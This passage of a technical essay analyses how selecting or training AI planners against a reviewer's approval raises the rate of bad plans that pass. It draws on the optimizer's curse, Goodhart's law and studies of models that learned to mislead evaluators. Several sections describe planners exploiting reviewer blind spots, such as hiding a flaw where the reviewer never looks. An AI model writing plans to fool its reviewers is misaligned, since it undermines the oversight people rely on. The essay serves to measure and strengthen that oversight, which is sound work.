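| 30 | 87% | 99.7% | 96% |

When the planner submits a new plan each time, the reviewer still approves 18% of the bad submissions, so an organisation that tracks only the miss rate per submission would not notice the effect of repeated attempts. It also has to record how many attempts each task took. Sending a resubmitted plan back to the reviewer who rejected it, with the original objection attached, removes most of the benefit of trying again.

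These two routes need different remedies. A limit on resubmissions does not stop a planner from writing 30 plans in private and submitting one.

### A rough idea of the reviewer is enough

Few planners know the exact probability that a plan will pass, but they may be able to estimate it roughly from past verdicts, a published checklist or the answers of a model similar to the reviewer. Suppose the planner marks 70% of plans with subtle flaws as "likely to pass" and mistakenly marks 20% of plans with obvious flaws the same way. If it has any marked plans, it submits one of them at random.

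Increasing the number of bad candidates from 10 to 30 raises the miss rate only from 31% to 32%, because with 10 the planner almost always has a marked plan to submit, and only 28% of marked plans have subtle flaws. So when the planner's information is poor, additional candidates soon make little difference, and the planner can raise the miss rate further only by learning more about the reviewer.

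A single formula covers all of these cases. Let w be how many times more often the planner submits a given bad plan than it would if it chose at random. Across all bad plans w averages 1, and the miss rate on submitted plans is

E[wp] = m + Cov(w, p)

The covariance, Cov(w, p), is positive when the reviewer tends to approve the same bad plans that the planner favours. A second review is a special case in which passing the first review multiplies each bad plan's share by p/m, so the covariance is the variance of p divided by m, as before.

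The formula does not depend on what the planner wants. A company that keeps whichever prompt template gets the most approvals is making the same kind of choice, even if everyone involved believes the approved plans are better, as many of them may be.

### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the plan with the highest score favours plans whose scores are too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and studied it in business decisions, where managers estimate the value of several options and take the one with the highest estimate. An Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Optimizer's curse*, reproduces the paper's simplest example, in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the manager overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.85 on average.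 The disappointment is smaller when the options really differ in value. This pattern still held after Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of faulty simulation results in the original paper.

Suppose that plan quality and scoring error are unrelated and that both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A plan's score is its quality plus its error, so scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the winner of 16 plans scores about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5 above average. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so each accounts for half of the winner's lead, or about 1.25.

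*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies the same model to AI systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the versions that score best. The fraction of the winner's lead that is real is s²/(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of quality and e is the standard deviation of the error. If the error variance were three times the variance in quality, only a quarter of the lead would be real.

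The winner is still better than the average plan, so the effect on the miss rate is less obvious. In this example, a plan is bad if its quality is below average, and the reviewer approves any plan that scores more than 1.41 above average. This strict reviewer approves about 16% of ordinary plans.

| What the planner submits | Share of submissions that are bad (b) | Miss rate (m) | Share of approved plans that are bad (q) |
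|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary plan | 50% | 2.5% | 7.9% |
| The best of 16 by the reviewer's own score | 5.9% | 78% | 4.9% |
| The best of 16 by a separate score with unrelated errors | 5.9% | below 8% | at most about 1% |

In the middle row, the planner submits whichever of 16 plans the reviewer would score highest, so bad plans become rare among its submissions. For a plan whose score is z standard deviations above average, the chance that it is bad equals the chance that a fresh standard normal draw exceeds z. For the highest of 16, this is the chance that a 17th draw would exceed the other 16, or 1 in 17. But a bad plan can win only if the reviewer greatly overrates it, so the reviewer approves 78% of the bad plans that win. The miss rate is about 31 times as high as before, even though an approved plan is less likely to be bad.

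The last row separates the effect of choosing good plans from the effect of choosing plans the reviewer overrates. If the planner's scoring errors are unrelated to the reviewer's, a below-average plan passes only if the reviewer's error exceeds 1.41, which happens at most 7.9% of the time. Ranking drafts with a copy of the reviewer, or with a closely related model, therefore removes most of the protection the review should provide. This is consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that verifiers accept wrong answers more often when the answers come from their own model family.

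Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that moves each estimate towards the average, and moves less reliable estimates further. In this example it would halve every plan's distance from the average. The forecasts would then be right on average, but the same plan would still score highest. The correction changes the choice only when some scores are known to be less reliable than others, as they might be for an unfamiliar kind of plan. It also needs a good estimate of the size of the errors, and a wide search tends to find the plans for which that estimate is wrong.

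Another common remedy, using separate data for choosing and for checking, has the same weakness. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined methods that fit one statistical model to choose decisions and a second, on different data, to estimate the benefit. In their simulation of assigning refugees to cities, no assignment could beat a random one, yet published methods reported employment gains of around 60%. They also showed that the problem can persist when the models are accurate, well calibrated and fitted to separate samples, because the two models can share a systematic error. A second reviewer trained in the same way as the first could fail for the same reason, though the simulation involved predicted outcomes for individuals, not written plans.

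Repeated revision can make a plan steadily worse while its recorded scores show only improvement. Suppose each proposed revision lowers a plan's quality by 1 point and the scoring error for each comparison has a standard deviation of 1. If the planner tries four revisions per round and keeps the highest-scoring one whenever it outscores the current plan, it will accept a revision in about half of the rounds. After 20 rounds, the plan is about 10 points worse, but the record shows about ten improvements. Hu and Tang's formula for this decline assumes fresh, independent scores in each round. It doesn't apply when a system reuses the same test items, because an early lucky score then raises the score that later revisions must beat.

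### Goodhart's law in plan review

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. Here the relationship is between a reviewer's approval and a plan's quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes several mechanisms that could break it.

Regressional Goodhart is another name for the optimizer's curse. Approval is imperfectly correlated with quality, so plans chosen for their high approval scores are, on average, worse than those scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* treats this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to correct, because Bayesian methods can account for it.

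Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search reaches plans unlike any on which the relationship between score and quality held. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 uses a format that confuses the reviewer and adds 10 points to its score without changing its quality. A planner choosing the best of 16 candidates has a 1.6% chance of having such a plan among them. With 5,000 candidates the chance is over 99%, and the extra points then determine which plan is chosen. As the number of candidates grows, the quality of the chosen plan rises at first and later falls back towards the average. This form is harder to anticipate because tests with a few dozen candidates would have shown only the rise.

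The shape of the error distribution therefore matters as much as the size of the errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the correlation between a measure and the true goal among the highest-scoring options. With normally distributed errors, the correlation weakens very slowly as selection becomes stricter, so stricter selection keeps helping a little. When very large errors are common enough (a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than that of the goal), the correlation turns negative and further selection does harm. For errors of this kind, they suggest that a measure with a correlation of 0.99 may be safe for picking the top 14% of options but not a smaller share, and that picking the top 1% safely would need a correlation of 0.99995.

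Most of these results assume that errors are unrelated to quality. That is unlikely for plans, since a reckless plan may leave out the details that would expose it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the error distribution has its heaviest tail for the worst options, maximising the measure can do unlimited damage. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops a version of the theory without the independence assumption. Nobody knows how a plan reviewer's errors are distributed at the extreme, and a sample of ordinary plans contains too few extreme cases to estimate this.

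Selecting for a feature can also break its correlation with quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be longer. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that aren't more informative. In the same way, a reviewer who has learned to trust plans with a long section on risks will approve more of these plans once planners select for the length of that section.

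In adversarial Goodhart, the planner works out which flaws the reviewer overlooks and deliberately writes a plan around one of them. Unlike the earlier mechanisms, which depend on how many plans the planner considers, this one depends on how well the planner understands the reviewer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured how scores and quality diverge as selection gets stronger, but its models were too weak to manipulate the measure. The paper warns that its fitted curves may not hold for models that can.

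### Whether planners should aim at approval at all

Some alignment researchers conclude that nobody should build a planner whose goal is a high evaluation. They distinguish a planner whose goal is for a bridge to stand from one whose goal is for an evaluator to judge that the bridge will stand. While both are weak, they write similar plans. As they improve, the second has more reason to look for plans that the evaluator overrates, because such a plan fully satisfies its goal. The evaluator would then need to be right about every plan that the planner could find.

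These researchers argue that checking a plan may be easier than writing one when the plan is honest, but not when its writer knows how the checking works. They therefore doubt the common argument that the evaluator can stay ahead because checking is easier. Making the evaluator smarter doesn't help much either if the planner improves at the same pace. They prefer a planner that cares about the outcome itself. Such a planner still evaluates its options and may make mistakes, but it doesn't want to be fooled and will avoid search methods that it expects to fool it.

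Critics accept that a planner may exploit its evaluator but doubt that the alternative avoids the problem. Developers have to train an AI system to care about sturdy bridges, and the training relies on people's judgements of what the system does. If those people sometimes reward a bridge that only looks sturdy, the system may learn to value the look of sturdiness. It will then search hard for plans that serve this slightly wrong goal. On this view, the evaluator's errors occur during the planner's training instead of during the review of its plans.

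Critics also think that requiring a perfect evaluator is too strict, since the evaluator only needs to be good enough that this particular planner can't exploit it. Giving it the planner's reasoning and training history as well as the finished plan would make many tricks harder. In their view, having the planner consider only two or three plans doesn't help, because the process that produced those plans may already have selected them strongly.

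The other side answers that a planner with slightly wrong values would usually still produce something close to what people wanted, whereas a planner that seeks high marks will find the plan, out of a vast number, on which the evaluator is most wrong. The two sides disagree about whether small errors in learned goals stay small when a capable system acts on them, and no experiment has settled this.

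The planner's goal matters less for estimating a miss rate than it does in this debate. The reviewer approved 78% of the bad plans from the planner in the middle row of the earlier table because that planner ranked its drafts with the reviewer's own score. This could have happened even if the planner's only goal was to produce good plans. Giving planners better goals should reduce deliberate exploitation, but it doesn't remove the errors that a planner and a reviewer share.

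### When choosing does no harm

If the planner's choice is unrelated to the reviewer's errors, the covariance between w and p is zero and m doesn't change. The covariance may be close to zero for a planner that submits the first plan it writes, or the cheapest one, unless cheap plans also have subtler flaws. It can also be negative. A planner that prefers short, clearly written plans may favour ones whose flaws are easy to see, which would bring the miss rate below 18%.

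Another harmless case arises when the reviewer judges every candidate and somebody picks at random among the approved ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* derives the result for a single task. Let s be the share of candidates that the reviewer approves, and assume that candidates for the task are independent of one another. Picking at random is the same as putting the candidates in random order and taking the first approved one. Whether that plan is bad doesn't depend on how many others are waiting behind it, so the chance is always q. Extra candidates only make it more likely that the reviewer approves something:

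P(the task ends with a good approved plan) = (1 − q) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

As n grows, this approaches 1 − q, which *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* calls the precision ceiling.

On a hard task where 90% of candidates are bad, with m = 18% and a = 90% as before, the reviewer approves 25.2% of candidates, and q is 64%. With one candidate, the chance of ending with a good approved plan is 9% and with a bad one 16%. With ten candidates, these chances rise to 34% and 61%. Their ratio is unchanged, but the organisation carries out many more bad plans because it carries out many more plans.

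The result holds for one task at a time. Suppose half of an organisation's tasks are like this one and half are easy, with only 10% of candidates bad. Across all tasks, q is about 17% with one candidate per task and about 32% with ten. The easy tasks usually had an approved plan already with one candidate, so most of the new approvals come from hard tasks, where most approved plans are bad. So q could nearly double across the organisation even if no planner favours any plan.

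If the planner chooses plans by their true quality, q falls, because it submits a bad plan only when every candidate is bad. With ten candidates for an easy task, that almost never happens. The few bad plans it still submits may be unusually convincing, so m can rise at the same time.

Most planners probably fall between picking for quality and picking for approval, and small differences in what the reviewer likes best can then decide the result. In the easy task, 90% of candidates are good, 9% have an obvious flaw and 1% have a subtle one. Good plans pass 90% of the time. The planner submits the candidate most likely to pass and breaks ties at random.

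| Pass probability of a subtly flawed plan | q with 1 candidate | q with 10 candidates | q with 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 2.1% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 90% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 95% | 2.2% | 10% | 65% |

The ordinary rates in the three rows are nearly identical, and no realistic audit could tell them apart. If the reviewer slightly prefers good plans to subtly flawed ones, choosing for approval removes nearly all the bad plans. If the reviewer slightly prefers the flawed ones, most approved plans are bad once the planner has 100 candidates. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves the general version for systems that submit the top-scoring candidate. As the number of candidates grows, the chance that the submitted answer is correct approaches the share of correct answers at the very top of the score range, regardless of the average over all approved answers.

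### A limit on the harm from choosing

However cleverly a planner chooses, it can't submit a plan that isn't among its candidates. If it picks one of n ordinary plans, the submission can be bad and approved only if at least one of the n is a bad plan that the reviewer would approve. Each ordinary plan has a chance of bm of being both. The chance that at least one of them is can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so

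P(submitted plan is bad and approved) ≤ n × bm

This limit holds whatever the planner knows or wants, and the candidates don't have to be independent. With b = 10% and m = 18%, bm is 1.8%, so when the planner chooses among 10 candidates, the chance that the chosen plan is bad and approved is at most 18%. A planner that knew all the pass probabilities and was trying to get bad plans approved would reach about 14%. With 56 or more candidates, the limit is above 100% and no longer useful.

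The limit of a factor of n applies to bm, the share of submissions that are both bad and approved, not to m alone. In the optimizer's-curse example, choosing among 16 plans multiplied m by about 31 because bad submissions became much rarer. But bm rose only from 1.3% to 4.6%, a factor of about 3.5, which is well below the limit of 16.

Jessica Taylor proposed a related safeguard in a paper on "quantilizers", which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI alignment, announced in *New paper* (2015). Taylor was concerned that a system that maximises a measure can do serious damage when the measure leaves out something people care about. For example, a trading system could crash the market if its measure doesn't count that as a harm. A quantilizer ranks ordinary options by the measure and picks at random from a top fraction instead of taking the best. If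 it picks from the top 1%, it chooses no option more than 100 times as often as ordinary sampling would, so a small chance of harm under ordinary sampling becomes at most 100 times as large.

Taking the best of 100 ordinary plans has the same limit, since it also submits any given plan at most 100 times as often as ordinary planning would. Either way, the protection depends on the ordinary plans being safe enough. Someone also has to decide what counts as ordinary, and if developers have already trained the planner on the reviewer's verdicts, its ordinary plans have already been shaped by selection.

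Using the limit takes a lot of auditing. Suppose an organisation lets its planner choose among 1,000 plans and wants at most a 1% chance that the chosen plan is bad and approved. The rate of bad approvals among ordinary plans then has to be below 1% / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 ordinary plans with no bad approvals, and an auditor has to check every plan the reviewer approved. At an hour per plan, that could take 150 people a full year. If the auditor catches only half of the bad plans, the number of ordinary plans needed doubles to about 600,000.

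A guarantee that takes less testing would need more information about the planner, because some planners can nearly reach the 1% limit. If exactly 1 in 100,000 ordinary plans is bad and certain to pass, a planner that can recognise such a plan will find one among 1,000 independent candidates 0.995% of the time.

The candidates are also easy to undercount. Suppose a planner revises a plan ten times, each time keeping whichever of two versions the reviewer would prefer. It has written about 20 versions, but its choices could have led to any of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, final plans. It could be up to 1,024 times as likely to end with a bad plan that passes as a planner that chose between the versions at random. After 20 such revisions, the maximum is more than a million times, which no feasible number of audits could offset.

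The limit is useless for a planner that designs its plan instead of choosing among drafts. Suppose the planner knows that the reviewer reads the budget summary but never opens the spreadsheet behind it, so it puts the flaw in the spreadsheet. Ordinary drafting might produce that plan once in a billion attempts, so n would have to be around a billion before the formula allowed for it. Three hundred thousand clean audits of ordinary plans would almost certainly include no such plan.

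## Measured effects of selection on approval errors

Some experiments on selection found that reviewers approved a larger share of the bad work (m rose), while others found that a larger share of the approved work was bad (q rose). People often cite these findings as if they were the same. But q can rise without any bad answer becoming more convincing, because harder tasks alone raise the base rate b.

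The experiments used reading questions, mathematics problems and short programs instead of plans, because researchers can establish which answers to these are right.

### Training on approval raised the miss rate

The most direct evidence on m comes from Wen and colleagues, who studied reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this common method, developers build a reward model that predicts how people would rate an output, then adjust a language model so that its outputs score well. They compared models of 7 billion parameters before and after this training on two tasks, which were choosing one of two answers to a reading question and arguing for it, and writing a program to solve a programming problem.

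The experiments used three training rewards. Two were reward models for the reading task, one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from different chatbots, and the other on people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of reading question. For programming, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated the simple tests that evaluators wrote themselves. The reward's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between two evaluators (0.63).

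The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. They had three minutes for each reading answer and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. Nobody saw the same question twice or knew which version of the model had produced an answer.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Miss rate m |
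|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. Assuming it didn't change at all, we can estimate how many more wrong answers the evaluators approved. Each newly approved wrong answer adds one approval and one error, while each newly rejected right answer removes one approval and adds one error. Half the sum of the changes in approvals and errors is therefore the increase in wrongly approved answers, about 8, 11 and 14 percentage points of all answers.

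The miss rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so harder questions can't explain the rise. In the reading task, each question had only two options, so both versions must have chosen the same wrong answer, and only the argument for it differed.

Carelessness doesn't explain the rise either. Depending on the set-up, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the model's training. They used the full three minutes on answers from both versions, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained version (558 seconds, compared with 540).

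Before training, when the model argued for a wrong answer, it sometimes supported one option at the start and the other at the end. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs had usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training some passed all of the evaluator's tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set. The evaluator recognized that the earlier model's program for the same problem was wrong, though it passed 58.3% of the full set.

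Part of the rise in m might come from better writing, which could make wrong answers more convincing whatever the reward. Wen and colleagues therefore also trained models with a reward for true correctness. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused much of the rise.

The sizes of these effects probably don't carry over to plan review. The models were small even by 2024 standards, the time limits were short, and evaluators approved nearly half of the wrong answers on the reading task before training. The experiment didn't test how experts would do with more time. It also never trained a model on the verdicts of the people who later judged it. A planner trained on its own reviewer's verdicts could learn that reviewer's weaknesses.

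### Which reviewer errors training can exploit

Training against approval is a stronger form of selection than choosing among finished drafts. The factor-of-n limit for picking among n drafts doesn't apply to training, because training changes what the planner writes next. A trick that earned approval once can become the planner's usual method.

That doesn't mean every reviewer error does more damage in training. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) tested the same faulty verifiers in both roles on grade-school mathematics problems. Each verifier picked the best of 32 answers from a 1-billion-parameter model and, separately, supplied the reward for training that model. With a perfect verifier, picking raised accuracy from 20.9% to 77.2%, and training raised it from 18.3% to 44.4%. The table shows how much of each gain remained with a faulty verifier.

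| Verifier | Gain kept when picking from 32 | Gain kept in training (two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses 10% of verdicts at random | 57% | 91% and 106% |
| Reverses 30% of verdicts at random | 14% | 61% and 83% (on a different test set) |
| Checks only the answer's format | almost none | 30% and 16% |

Training draws on thousands of verdicts, so random errors largely average out, whereas picking a single answer depends on a few verdicts that may be wrong. Systematic errors don't average out in training. The model trained on the format check learned to give 97% of its answers in the right format, but its accuracy reached only 26.0% in one run and 22.5% in the other.

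If this holds for plan review, a planner in training would learn little from a reviewer's occasional mistakes but a lot from a kind of flaw the reviewer consistently misses. The evidence is thin because Hou trained one small model, with two runs per verifier, and the verifier was a program.

### Harder tasks raised the share of approved work that was bad

Rao and colleagues found that q rose. They had a language model write up to eight solutions to each mathematics problem, and a verifier passed any solution with the right final answer, even if the reasoning was wrong. They grouped the problems by how many attempts the model needed. In the easiest group, one of the first two solutions passed and the other failed. In the second group, the first pass came on the third or fourth attempt, and in the third group it came on the fifth to eighth.

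Mathematicians then judged 100 approved solutions from each group without knowing which group each solution came from, and two AI judges each assessed 1,000 per group.

| Attempts needed | Wrong, according to mathematicians | Wrong, according to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Wrong, according to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

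The difference between 28% and 35% could easily be due to chance in samples of this size, but the difference between 28% and 49% probably isn't. Both AI judges found the same trend but reported far fewer wrong solutions in every group.

Rao and colleagues explain the rise with a model in which the verifier approves every correct solution and has the same miss rate, m, on every problem. If m is 10%, q is about 9% on a problem where half of the solutions are bad, and 47% where nine in ten are bad. In this model, harder problems raise q even if their wrong solutions are no harder to detect.

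The experiment can't confirm that m stayed constant, because nobody judged the rejected solutions. A rough calculation suggests that m may have fallen as problems got harder. Suppose half of the solutions in the easiest group passed. Since 28% of those were wrong, 14% of the group's solutions were wrong but passed, and 36% were correct and passed. If every rejected solution was wrong, 64% of the group's solutions were wrong, so m was 14/64, or about 22%. Pass rates of 1 in 3.5 and 1 in 6.5 for the two harder groups give about 12% and 8%. These pass rates are guesses based on when the first pass came, but the results give no sign that wrong solutions to harder problems were more convincing.

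In Hou's experiment, the verifier reversed 10% of verdicts, so its miss rate m was known to be exactly 10%. The formula for q implies that about 30% of all the answers it approved were wrong. But when it picked one answer per question, 47% of the picks were wrong. The rate was higher mainly because most of the approved answers came from easy questions, while picking one per question gave hard questions equal weight. Questions on which the verifier approved nothing account for a small part of the difference.

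Extra attempts also give a planner more chances to benefit from a verifier's mistakes. When Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of the reference answers with 0, the model matched a false reference 4.3% of the time with two attempts per problem and 28.1% with 16. If every attempt had the same chance of a match, a rate of 4.3% with two attempts would rise to about 30% with 16, so the number of attempts explains nearly all of the increase. Even so, the model trained on the results of 16 attempts was more accurate (19.1%) than the one trained on the results of two (12.7%). Rao and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to a shortage of useful training examples.

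### Repeated attempts at programming tasks

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* reports a similar rise in q for programs. Models kept writing programs for a task until one passed a benchmark's standard tests, and a larger hidden set of tests then showed which of these were wrong. The share of passing programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, steeply for some models and slowly for others. Later approvals came mainly from hard tasks, as in the earlier example of easy and hard tasks.

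The paper includes a simplified version with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. 58% of tasks are easy, and the model gets them right 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and it gets them right 13% of the time. The tests pass every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. We can calculate q for each attempt from these values.

| Attempt | q for programs approved on this attempt | q for all programs approved so far |
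|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 42% | 21% |
| 3 | 58% | 24% |
| 5 | 62% | 27% |

The miss rate is 25% throughout. By the fifth attempt, nearly every remaining task is hard, and most of the programs that pass are wrong. A plan approved on its fifth submission might likewise need a closer audit than one approved on its first, although a planner that learns from each rejection could improve in ways this model does not include.

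The best number of attempts depends on how much harm a mistake does. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even when computing time was left out of the calculation.

### Why stronger models can have both more and fewer "false positives"

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* reports that weaker models produce more false positives. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that stronger models produce more, and calls this a replication of the earlier finding. The results are compatible because the first paper's rate is q and the second's is m.

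On HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks with extra tests, m ranged from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for the much stronger GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the ranking by m was almost the same as the ranking by accuracy.

To see how q can fall while m rises, suppose that 90% of the weak model's programs are bad and 15% of the strong model's are, and that every good program passes. Out of 1,000 programs from each:

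| Model | Bad programs | m | Bad programs approved | Good programs approved | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 900 | 1.5% | about 14 | 100 | 12% |
| Strong | 150 | 31% | about 47 | 850 | 5% |

If an organisation switched to the strong model, a smaller share of the programs it approved would be bad. But it would approve more bad programs in total, and its tests would catch a smaller share of them.

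Stronger models fail on fewer tasks, and their remaining failures may be concentrated where the standard tests are weakest, so this doesn't prove that their errors are harder to catch on the same task. The comparison shows how m varies with the planner's ability before any selection, because nobody selected the programs for their chance of passing.

When a verifier gives scores instead of a fixed pass or fail, setting a separate threshold for each model can remove the difference in how often their wrong answers pass. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* compared wrong answers from two versions of Llama 3.1 on the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed the larger version's wrong answers more often. After the threshold was reset for each version so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 did, which is what chance would produce. The reward models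 had generally given the larger version's answers higher scores, whether right or wrong.

The same correction might work for a reviewer who scores every plan from a new, more fluent planner too generously. The organisation would first need a sample of that planner's plans whose quality it already knew.

### How far AI judges agree on wrong answers

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* also measured how much room AI judges leave for selection to increase approval errors. A judge picked at random from a group of eight approved 93.1% of correct MATH-500 answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers won approval from at least six of the eight judges. If each judge had approved wrong answers independently at the 50.7% rate, about 15% would have.

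These were ordinary answers, not chosen for their ability to fool a judge. If a planner could recognise the most convincing third of the wrong answers and submitted only those, a randomly chosen judge would miss at least 75% of them on average, compared with 51% of wrong answers in general.

Adding more opinions didn't help on these problems. A majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges approved 53.4% of wrong answers, slightly more than a single call did. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using nine calls reduced approvals of wrong answers by a quarter and increased approvals of correct ones. The value of extra reviewers therefore depends on how often they make the same mistakes, which an organisation has to measure on its own work.

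### Optimising against learned reward models

The best-known measurements of selecting outputs by a learned score come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). The study used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. The researchers then used a smaller reward model's score to select outputs or to train the model producing them, and rated the results with the gold model. With more selection or training, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

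For picking the best of n outputs, the gold score followed

score gained = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the outputs from ordinary ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), and any further selection lowers true quality. The gain from training followed a similar curve, d(α − β ln d), with a different penalty term. The peaks were higher with larger reward models.

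The curves describe average quality, so they give neither m nor q. The researchers also fitted them to outputs that no person had judged. In Wen and colleagues' later experiment with human evaluators, correctness stayed roughly level instead of falling.

More recent results vary with the task. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* tested choosing the best of 4 to 64 answers by a combined score from many verifiers. On MATH-500, the chosen answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by AI judges. On GPQA, it was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge call.

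Training on the results of more attempts hasn't had a consistent effect either. When Rao and colleagues increased the attempts per problem from two to 16, average accuracy fell from 21.7% to 20.7% for one model and rose from 56.7% to 57.8% for another. Their verifier compared final answers with a reference, so the experiment didn't test a learned reward model. Overoptimisation remains a well-supported risk, but the 2022 curves can't predict how much selection a particular reviewer can withstand.

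### The experiment that plan review needs

None of these experiments both varied the planner's strength and had people review whole plans whose quality was later established. Wen and colleagues used human reviewers but had them review short answers and programs. The comparison of 17 models varied the planner's strength but used automated tests instead of human reviewers.

A suitable experiment would give the same tasks to several planners of different ability. Each would submit its first draft in one condition and the draft most likely to win approval in another. Reviewers would have realistic time and tools, and wouldn't know which planner or condition a plan came from. The researchers would then establish the quality of both approved and rejected plans, for instance by carrying them out in a simulation, so that they could report m and q separately. Comparing planners on tasks where they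 all produced bad plans would help separate the effect of more convincing errors from that of harder tasks.

Such an experiment would take a lot of work, especially with strong planners. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in m from 20% to 35%, researchers need about 140 bad plans in each condition. They can't use planted flaws to reach that number, because the experiment has to measure how often the planner's own flaws pass review. If only 5% of a planner's first drafts are bad, it has to write about 2,800 drafts to produce 140 bad ones, and someone has to determine whether each draft is bad.

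## Testing reviewers with flaws chosen to get past them

A tester can imitate how a planner selects flaws that get past reviewers, without waiting for a strong planner to produce enough bad plans. The tester can reuse flaws that earlier reviewers missed, generate many flawed plans and keep the most convincing ones, or ask somebody to try to get a bad plan approved. These tests usually give higher miss rates than ordinary planted flaws, and each rate applies to a different kind of planner.

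### Reusing flaws that earlier reviewers missed

The easiest of these tests to run uses the records of an ordinary planting programme. The tester takes plans with planted flaws that one reviewer approved and gives them to another reviewer of the same kind who hasn't seen them. The tester can also keep only the plans that passed two or three times. The table extends the earlier example, in which nine in ten bad plans had a 10% chance of passing and the rest had a 90% chance.

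| Earlier reviewers who all approved the plan | Miss rate of the next reviewer | Bad plans needed, on average, to find one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 5.6 |
| 2 | 82% | 11 |
| 3 | 89% | 14 |

For flaws the reviewer has already approved k times, the test estimates E[pᵏ⁺¹]/E[pᵏ], where p is a flaw's probability of passing. The last column, 1/E[pᵏ], is the average number of bad plans a planner would have to draft to find one that passes k times. With k = 2, the test imitates a planner that drafts about 11 bad plans, tries each on two private copies of the reviewer, and submits one that passed both times. Collecting 50 such flaws would take about 560 planted ones.

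A looser rule raises the miss rate less. OpenAI's rule for its contractors was that a critic had to miss the bug at least once in three attempts. In this example, that rule would raise the miss rate only from 18% to 33%. The tester therefore has to report the exact rule, how many flaws the collection started with, and whether the earlier reviewers resembled the present one.

A collection of past misses covers only what somebody has already tried. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers in the United States, had this problem in one of its testing programmes. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Aviation Security* (2019) that the programme's managers chose tests mainly by judging which procedures screeners often overlook. In its risk assessment, TSA had described 20 ways to attack through the faster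 lanes for vetted passengers, but only one of the programme's 30 tests for the 2017 fiscal year used those lanes.

### Keeping the most convincing flawed plans

To simulate selection more directly, the tester has a model write many plans for tasks with known answers and discards the sound ones. A stand-in for the reviewer ranks the rest by how likely the reviewer is to approve them, and the tester gives the top-ranked plans to the real reviewer. The share that the reviewer approves estimates the miss rate for a planner that writes the same number of bad drafts and predicts the reviewer's verdicts about as well as the stand-in does.

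That second condition matters a lot. Suppose the reviewer approves 18% of flawed plans, and both the reviewer's and the stand-in's scores are normally distributed. The table shows how often the reviewer approves the plan that the stand-in scores highest.

| Correlation between stand-in and reviewer | Best of 10 flawed plans | Best of 100 flawed plans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 32% | 43% |
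| 0.6 | 50% | 76% |
| 0.9 | 75% | 99% |

A tester with a poor stand-in for the reviewer could generate 100 drafts per task and report an approval rate of 43%, while a planner with a close copy of the reviewer would reach 99%. The tester should therefore report the correlation between the stand-in's scores and the reviewer's, along with the number of drafts. The tester must calculate this correlation from flawed plans alone, because scores for a mixture of good and bad plans will correlate whenever both the stand-in and the reviewer can tell good from bad.

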